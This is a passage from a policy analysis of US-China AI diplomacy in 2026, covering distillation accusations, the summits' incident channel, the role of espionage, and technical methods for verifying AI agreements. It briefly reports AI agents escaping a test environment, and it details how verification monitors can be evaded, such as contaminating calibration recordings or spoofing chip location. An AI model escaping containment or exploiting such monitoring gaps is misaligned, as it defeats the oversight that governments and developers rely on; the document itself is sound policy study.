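The dialogue then fell behind schedule. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides would meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. In early September, Reuters reported plans for mid-month talks, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but a White House official told the agency that no such meeting was planned.

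Washington and Beijing reportedly wanted to discuss different things, according to *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026). Washington's first concern was AI-directed cyberattacks, and it wanted laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information that could stop such attacks from spreading. Beijing wanted to reopen the export controls that keep high-end chips out of China. American officials had also hoped to set up a joint working group of people with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate. In the end, AI became one item in a pre-summit trade meeting between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

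The best-known accusation of the year came on 8 September, after most of these delays, so it cannot have caused them. The April memo could have caused them, but it did not prevent the agreement in May. The quarrel over the agenda explains the delays more directly.

### What the quarrel over distillation is about

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American frontier models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

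Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which transfers part of the second model's ability without copying its weights. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the questions and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that, given a question and the answer so far, it assigns a higher probability to the next word the teacher wrote. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions in a similar way to the teacher. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

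In the original form of distillation, the developer owns both the teacher and student models and can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word. An outsider who pays for access usually sees only the teacher's output text, which carries much less information per answer. This is one reason outsiders ask so many questions.

Stealing weights is a different operation with different consequences.

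| | Distillation | Stealing weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | Answers, and through them part of the model's ability | The whole model |
| How | Opening accounts, often under false names, and asking questions | Breaking into a company's computers or recruiting an insider |
| What the taker still needs | A capable model of its own and the chips to train it | Chips to run the model |
| What the owner can do | Close accounts, restrict or alter answers | Very little once the file is gone |
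| Rule most clearly broken | The company's terms of use | Criminal law |

The American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to how the Chinese companies obtained the answers. American companies forbid customers to use their models to train competitors, and some do not sell to China at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says the company keeps its Claude models off the Chinese market for national security reasons. According to the agencies, Chinese developers got around such bans by using resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and by spreading their traffic over many providers so that nobody would see all of it. Anthropic alleges that one network ran tens of thousands of accounts at once (Fortune, 2026). It also reported that MiniMax, during one campaign, redirected nearly half its traffic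 to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

China's commerce ministry responded on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold the AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed to.

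The comparison with American companies is only partly fair. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights under licences that permit distillation, as DeepSeek explicitly did with R1. American companies therefore have permission to train on R1's answers, but a Chinese company that reaches Claude through a chain of resellers is evading a ban. The charge of double standards is stronger when it concerns American companies' own training data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over roughly 500,000 books. American copyright law also generally does not protect text written solely by a machine, so "theft" is an imprecise word for what may be mainly a breach of contract by fraudulent means.

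The advisory has weaknesses too. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work rather than a supplement to it, but scale alone is poor evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives a figure of 151 million training queries in Alibaba's case. At an assumed thousand tokens each, that would be about 150 billion tokens, less than half of 1 per cent of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models in 2025. The agencies may still be right, because a small amount of very good data late in training can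 matter a great deal.

The word "likely" in the advisory matters most for trust between the governments. A state that probably knew its companies were copying a rival's models and did nothing has revealed less about how it might treat an agreement than a state that ordered the copying, particularly if it regards the practice as lawful. China had never promised to prevent distillation. Its closest promise was its 2015 pledge on trade secrets, and it would deny that a model's answers to paying customers are trade secrets.

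One of the agencies' recommendations could reduce trust. They advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. A Chinese customer who hears of this has reason to doubt any answer from an American model, even an unaltered answer to an innocent question.

### From accusation to alert channel in sixteen days

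Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to pass their customers' questions to Claude and had presented the answers as their own. The laboratories could then keep the exchanges as training data. Some of those customers worked for China's armed forces and defence companies, and their questions included surveillance data and weapons plans.

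If that is right, Chinese companies gave Chinese military secrets to an American company while copying an American model. Both governments had reason to be angry, and a Chinese security official might well have worried more about the leak than the accusation.

Anthropic is not a neutral source, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the United States to crack down on distillation and chip smuggling and to block sales of chip-making equipment to China. On 12 September, Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that the United States was ahead and should stay there. Chinese state media called the proposal a ploy to hold China back. The next day, Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, published an essay warning that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

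By then, expectations for the Washington summit were low. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected little beyond a statement of principles and thought concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis" first.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) report much the same terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between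 their militaries. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and the one-page Chinese statement gave little detail.

An incident channel lets one government warn another that, for example, an AI agent has escaped from a test and is attacking computers abroad, so that the other doesn't mistake it for a deliberate attack. It doesn't oblige anyone to build less, slow down or let inspectors in. Neither side's announcement included the joint working group, which might have led to such commitments.

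### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, in worse circumstances. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Jensen Huang had also just resigned as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia over what Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, calls a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

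According to Bessent, the allegations did not come up when the two presidents met. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counts an understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements. The understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how much further is unclear because Bessent described it in two ways in one television interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own targets in the middle of a battle would break the first rule but probably not the second.

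Bessent also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. That is probably true, but partly because the understanding does not restrict the competition. Each military can keep automating its surveillance, planning and cyber operations as long as a person approves the larger decisions. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether that person weighed the decision or approved it without thought.

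### Spies at the conference table

Chinese and American academics and retired officials have held regular unofficial meetings, known as track-two dialogues, since 2024. China wants more of them, and participants say they build understanding and help prepare for official talks. American officials are sceptical and allege that China sends spies to the meetings.

At least one participant in meetings between American and Chinese AI experts probably reports to an intelligence service. This can be useful. An American expert who explains why a certain kind of AI test matters presumably wants the Chinese government to hear the explanation, and a participant with contacts in the security ministry may pass it on faster than a professor would. But an expert may also reveal how a laboratory guards its models or what its unreleased models can do. Participants can reduce that risk by deciding beforehand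 what to leave out.

Some former American officials argue that the United States also learns from talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, as saying that talks give Americans "visibility into where China is going". Chu was speaking in July about dialogue in general, not answering the allegation about spies. She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would conclude that the Americans also come to collect intelligence. Both sides can believe this about each other and still attend, as long as each expects to learn more than it reveals.

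### Who signed the wider declarations, and who refused

Distrust between the United States and China also affects agreements with many more members. Spying is probably not the main obstacle to these agreements, because countries have seldom cited it or stayed away from texts signed by countries that accused them of spying.

At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Two months earlier, British newspapers had reported the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China (prosecutors dropped the case in 2025), and some Conservative MPs wanted the government to withdraw China's invitation. The government kept the invitation but left China out of a smaller meeting on the second day,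 where like-minded governments and companies agreed on testing new models before release. China could therefore join the statement of principle but not the cooperation that involved access to models. This is roughly what one would expect if distrust limits how far agreements go but does not prevent them.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU joined a ministers' statement. China took part but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, this time including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the text was not clear enough in practice about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vance also warned other countries that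 buying technology from authoritarian states would let those states into their information systems. This warning about spying concerned whose equipment to buy and was not the main reason for refusing the text.

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Kratsios told the same summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration governed very little.

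The record on military AI is worse. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third meeting, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to bind themselves while adversaries move ahead. Some delegates also blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe.

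Brekelmans's explanation supports the view that distrust narrows agreement, since a government that expected its rivals to respect the same limits would have less reason to refuse them. It gives much less support to the claim that spying produces the distrust, because a government can fear a rival's drones without having caught any spies.

The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI that July, both without a vote. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session set for Geneva in July 2026. When it approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate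 called the panel an overreach and said that governing AI was not the UN's business. The panel summarises published research, which is of little use to spies, so fear of espionage cannot explain the American vote.

China has meanwhile built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. It proposed the organisation in 2025 and founded it with 28 other countries in July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai. Asia Times describes China's partners as mainly countries of the Global South, and reports that Chinese commentators believed this success had frightened Washington into seeking talks. Trump had already agreed to the talks in May, before the organisation was founded, which makes that explanation less likely. The organisation promises poorer countries help with AI that they might not get from Washington. If it writes its own standards, countries may have to choose between two sets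 of rules, and old accusations of spying would make the two harder to merge.

### How much of this is due to spying?

A useful check is to set the exposures and accusations beside what the two governments agreed next.

| Exposure or accusation | Next agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies confirm Chinese spying on telephone networks, 13 November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, 16 November 2024 | 3 days |
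| White House memo on distillation, 23 April 2026 | Restart of AI talks, mid-May 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| Advisory on distillation, 8 September 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue, 24 September 2026 | 16 days |
| Alleged spying scandal around Nvidia, shortly before the Shenzhen summit | Humans in military decisions, 19 November 2026 | Short |

The four cases in the table count against the idea that a spying scandal reliably stops the two governments from agreeing on AI. But four cases are few, each summit's date was set well in advance, and the table does not show that accusations help. The longest gap in the talks, between November 2024 and May 2026, began with a change of president in Washington, which is a more obvious cause than any exposure of spying.

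A spying scandal can interrupt diplomacy. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon appeared over the United States, Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing and did not go until June. Television had shown the balloon nationwide, and a visit that week would have been politically awkward, much as Brazilian President Dilma Rousseff's planned visit to Washington would have been in 2013. A company's list of accounts that violated its terms of use does not create the same pressure.

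Even if all the spying stopped, other obstacles to an agreement would remain. Trump wants to keep the American lead, and a government with that aim has little interest in mutual limits, however much it trusts the other side. It is playing the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. China also has a reason to be cautious. It has long resisted negotiating with the United States in areas where it thinks it is behind, because it fears an agreement would lock in the gap, and by one estimate it has a seventh of America's computing power.

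Export controls on chips are a separate obstacle. China has often asked for looser controls in return for talking about AI, though an adviser to the Chinese government says this may be changing because Chinese laboratories have released several impressive models since April. The obstacle is still partly linked to spying, because each report of distillation strengthens the Americans who want tighter controls, and China then brings up those controls in the talks. Spying can therefore harm negotiations through trade policy even when the negotiators' trust in each other has not changed.

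Even without spying, governments have trouble negotiating when they haven't settled their own positions. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so the Americans are often unsure whom to negotiate with or whether that person is allowed to depart from the prepared text. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party may be ready to create a central group to take charge. On the American side, Bessent had to play down his differences with the commerce secretary over chips.

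The best evidence that spying did harm concerns how little the two sides agreed to. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* dates the fading of bolder hopes to 8 September, the day of the advisory, and the summit did not produce the joint working group, though it might have without the accusations. But the same article, published four days before the summit, predicted parallel statements at most, and the two presidents then agreed on a channel and a regular dialogue, so well-informed observers had overestimated the damage. Spying looks like one of several reasons why the agreements are shallow, and probably a smaller one than the American wish to stay ahead and the Chinese fear of being held back.

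### Why a narrow agreement came so quickly

An incident channel needs very little trust. Suppose a government gains 1 if the other side uses the channel honestly and loses 0.1 if the other side uses it to mislead. With trust *p*, joining is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 0.1 × (1 − *p*), or above about 0.09. These figures are invented, but the contrast with the trust of two-thirds that restraint needed in the earlier table is realistic. A government could conclude from the advisory that China is quite unreliable and still want an incident channel with it.

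The need for one had also become clearer. OpenAI had revealed that thousands of its AI agents had escaped from their test environment, and in September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". Such incidents frighten both governments for the same reason, and neither gains if the other mistakes one for an attack.

The accusations left room for a deal. The American agencies named companies and said only that the Chinese government was likely to have known, so Xi could come to Washington without having to answer for them. China's commerce ministry denied everything in a statement that also offered talks. Both governments wanted the summit to succeed for trade reasons, and a channel on AI was an easy result to announce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said of the Shenzhen meeting that both sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, which can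 also build trust. Chen was referring to farm trade and counted AI among the contentious subjects, but the same reasoning applies to the incident channel.

The accusation and the agreement may also have had a common cause. Officials who want a tougher policy have most reason to publish their evidence just before a summit, when it might still influence the outcome. If so, a short gap between a scandal and a deal mostly reflects the diplomatic calendar and is weak evidence of how well trust holds up.

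Distrust may do more harm when a government has to use the channel. A government reporting that an AI system has escaped has to admit what the system can do and that its safeguards failed, which the other side's spies would like to know. It may decide to wait, and the government receiving the report may suspect a cover story. The American and Chinese militaries have already had this trouble with telephone calls. After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

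## Why inspection can look like spying

Much like spies, inspectors enter guarded buildings, count equipment, question staff and report what they learn to foreigners. Inspection may therefore not repair most of the damage that spying scandals do, even though a government that can check an agreement needs less trust to sign one.

An inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

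### When no level of monitoring is acceptable

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that might secretly arm and a monitor that wants to prevent it. In each round, the monitor either makes an offer on the issues they dispute or acts against the other state through war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The state that might arm decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in weapons. An investment succeeds with probability λ in each round. If it fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

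In this model, everyone learns of a finished weapon, so cheating is discovered in a given round with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Ignoring the discount for delay, a deal deters cheating if that probability, multiplied by what the cheat would lose if the deal collapsed, is at least the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. This condition sets the lowest acceptable level of monitoring.

The inspected state's security limits how much inspection it can accept. Inspectors may recruit informants, find targets for air strikes or notice that defences are weak. If they learn enough, the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or out-arming the other state than by keeping the deal. A state that expects this will not let inspectors in. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow. If satellites and spies already provide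 enough monitoring, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that without the trade-off a deal would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected state could open up until the monitor was satisfied. The proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain. That assumption is reasonable for missiles but less so for AI, since a government could hide a forbidden model's weights on a few disks.

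Suppose, using invented figures, that a state gains 2 points by cheating on an AI agreement and loses 5 if it is caught. If inspection detects cheating with probability *d*, cheating is worth 2 − 5*d* on average, so *d* must be at least 0.4 to remove the expected gain. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 2 points to the inspected state, before counting the secrets it gives away.

| Method | Chance of detecting cheating | Value of secrets exposed | Agreement's value after exposure | Deal? |
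|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | No, cheating still pays |
| Full access | 0.4 | 3 | −1 | No, inspection costs too much |
| A better method | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The harm a state expects from being inspected depends partly on what it thinks the inspectors will do with what they see. Suppose it would lose 6 if its secrets reached the other side's war planners. It signs if it puts the chance of this at one in six, for an expected loss of 1, but refuses if it thinks the chance is even, for an expected loss of 3. A spying scandal can therefore do harm in two ways, because the victim wants to inspect the other side more closely and is less willing to admit the other side's inspectors.

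A less ambitious agreement needs less monitoring. If the gain from cheating were only 1, a detection probability of 0.2 would be enough, and outside monitoring would suffice. Coe and Vaynman also argue that limiting nuclear arsenals to a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less. Likewise, an AI agreement that left both sides with strong models would be easier to check than one that left them with none.

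States also fear that inspectors will see their weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this was acceptable only if other countries did not know. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which took years to build in the open, so spies could count them.

### The quarrel over how many inspections

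In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. The Soviet government objected that these visits would help American espionage.

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2, an American spy plane, deep inside their territory, and the summit in Paris that month collapsed. Talks about foreign inspectors continued despite the exposure. In August, according to TIME's chronology, the Soviets offered three on-site inspections in reply to an American proposal of 20. They withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

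By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections, and the Soviets said they might agree to two or three. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, told him that officials had considered falling back to five or six but had no evidence that Moscow would accept. Wiesner could not tell whether Khrushchev was bargaining hard, did not want a ban, or could not go above three for internal political reasons. The Kennedy administration also disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

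Fear of spies explains the refusal of 1961 better than the stalemate of 1963. A government that accepts three visits a year to the sites of suspected explosions would reveal few additional secrets by accepting seven, especially if it can control the inspectors' route. By 1963 the number of visits had probably become a matter of prestige and domestic politics on both sides.

In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an oral history project of American diplomats. They removed the trade-off by exempting the one kind of test that required inspectors. The exemption was a serious drawback, because the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

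The United States and the Soviet Union later signed mostly agreements that each could check from outside the other's territory. The Soviet leadership did not accept intrusive inspections of its missile sites until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The test-ban dispute probably did not cause this long refusal, since Moscow had objected to inspectors before the dispute began. But the dispute gave neither side any experience of inspections, which might have calmed the fear of spying.

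Coe and Vaynman describe how the INF negotiators overcame this problem. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. They later proposed continuous access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, between the two rounds of talks, and this change of leadership may also have helped. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that such political changes can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

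### Inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check. In theory, a neutral inspector avoids the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. But the United States was secretly helping Saddam Hussein's opponents at the time. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam.

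Saddam's safety depended on the same places that inspectors most needed to see. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. The security service that concealed the weapons programmes also provided his bodyguards. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and in captured recordings its officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

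Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, refusing inspection is weak evidence of guilt if an innocent government with a leader to protect would refuse about as often as a guilty one.

Iraq had earned much of the suspicion, however. It had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that, if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have opened up completely and the 2003 war would not have happened. A government that plans to restart its programmes has another good reason to keep permanent inspectors out.

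The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and newspapers reported the intelligence operation a few weeks later. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The spying gave Iraq a strong argument for refusing, but Iraq also wanted sanctions lifted, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the spying.

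The case also gave later governments a documented example of what Moscow had alleged in 1961. Coe and Vaynman see the same fear in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have collected information for air strikes.

### What an AI inspector would need to see

An AI agreement might limit the computing power used to train a model, require certain tests before release or restrict military uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a state declares is what it says it is, and that no undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres.

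| What inspectors examine | What it helps to prove | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much training a state could do | Its total capacity, its suppliers and where to aim a missile |
| Power use | Roughly how hard the chips are working | When a large project starts and stops |
| Training runs | Whether a model stayed within the limits | Valuable methods and secret or private data |
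| Weights | Which model the state tested or released | The whole model |
| Test results | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | How well it attacks networks, and what the testers know about weapons |

The trade-off is especially severe for model weights because an AI inspector might leave with a copy of them, whereas a Soviet inspector who saw an American missile could not take it.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian companies own the sites and keep few state secrets there. Many AI data centres are like this, but fewer will be as armed forces and intelligence services use these companies' models. AI laboratories also become harder to open to inspectors when a government takes control of them.

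### Finding the chips

In the simplest method, a state declares its AI chips, and inspectors visit the data centres to count them and install cameras to make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could do this immediately if governments gave them access. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. A state could defeat the method by leaving chips off its declaration or smuggling in others.

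A remote check of a chip's location reveals less than an on-site inspection. Servers in known places send the chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a short delay indicates that the chip is near. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends its message puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of that server. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place.

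Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure their size in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building, so satellite images usually reveal it. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is hiding it. They estimate that investigators could trace most of the world's 20 million AI chips to an owner but would still be missing about a million.

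How much hidden chips matter depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to cap a single training run at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, 10,000 hidden chips would perform roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. That would break the two stricter limits, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, but not the other two, both 10²⁷. A high limit is easier to verify but allows more powerful models, and developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability.

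### Checking what the chips do

A power meter outside the machine reveals little about the work, and the operator cannot tamper with it from inside. But it is a poor guide to how much computing took place, because the energy an operation takes depends on how the operator runs the machine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia chips and found that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

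When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and the operator accepted further restrictions, the figure fell to about 6 per cent. If that held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide the work of about 6,000 chips.

Inspectors can check an operator's record of a training run by re-running parts of it. The operator keeps a log of each run, including the code, the data and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random. For each one, a computer cluster that both sides trust starts from the saved copy, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they match, the inspectors count those chip-hours as explained, then check whether enough unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run. A state might defeat the check with code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. The cluster must also handle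 the weights and data that the operator most wants to protect, and Scher and Thiergart call a cluster trusted by both rivals "a tall order".

Another method looks for work that differs from what the operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test of this method on one AI chip. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded it during permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling). Software learned the patterns in those recordings and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson then hid 188 short episodes of training among the permitted work. The software caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

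The monitor's weak point is the recordings used to calibrate it. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor gave almost constant false alarms while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the fault. When the recordings included some training, the monitor missed hidden training. About a minute and a half of training in half an hour of calibration recordings was enough to conceal the best-disguised run. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely, which requires more access. The experiment also used a small model, and no operator was adapting to the monitor.

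Inspectors could instead watch the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway through which all traffic must pass. It removes places in the data packets where someone could hide a message, then computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the content. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator can watch the line that carries them to make sure nothing else gets out. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

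The gateway makes it hard to send the results of secret training out through the cables, but it cannot prevent the training itself. A state could carry the results out on a disk or use a connection the inspectors did not know about, so guards would still have to watch the building.

Limiting the connections between chips would reveal even less. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the wiring but not the code. Hidden cables would defeat this, and training methods that need less communication might too.

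Chips could also record their own work and sign the record. Baker and colleagues think this could give the most complete view of what chips do, but both states would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. A Chinese official would have good reason to distrust a monitoring circuit in an American chip, and a state with physical access to its chips might tamper with them.

### Testing models and asking people

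The two states could test a model without copying it in a sealed computing environment that runs only code both have approved and releases only the result. The inspected state might submit a weaker model than the one it uses, so inspectors would have to compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the system in use. A national intelligence service may be able to break the seal, and even if neither state cheats, the test may miss a dangerous ability.

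Large AI projects employ many engineers who could provide evidence, and an agreement could protect those who report violations or let inspectors interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. A state can undermine the methods by keeping that group small or threatening its members' families.

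Baker and colleagues also list national intelligence work, including human spies and hacking, as one of six layers of verification. The target cannot easily tell a hacker checking for a forbidden training run from one stealing the model. If an agreement relied on this work, each side would have to expect the other to spy on it, and discovering that spying would be weaker evidence of bad faith.

### Research that rivals could do together

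Joint research on these methods could make both sides more willing to trust them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of joint safety work by whether each could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged verification research and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and model evaluations.

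Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly contain what both sides already know. Verification research is usually used to confirm claims about a system and does little to improve the system itself. Evaluations are riskier because the techniques that draw out a model's best performance in a test can also make the model more useful. Testing hacking ability may also require secret knowledge. Shared computers can be used for other purposes, and a partner might sabotage them.

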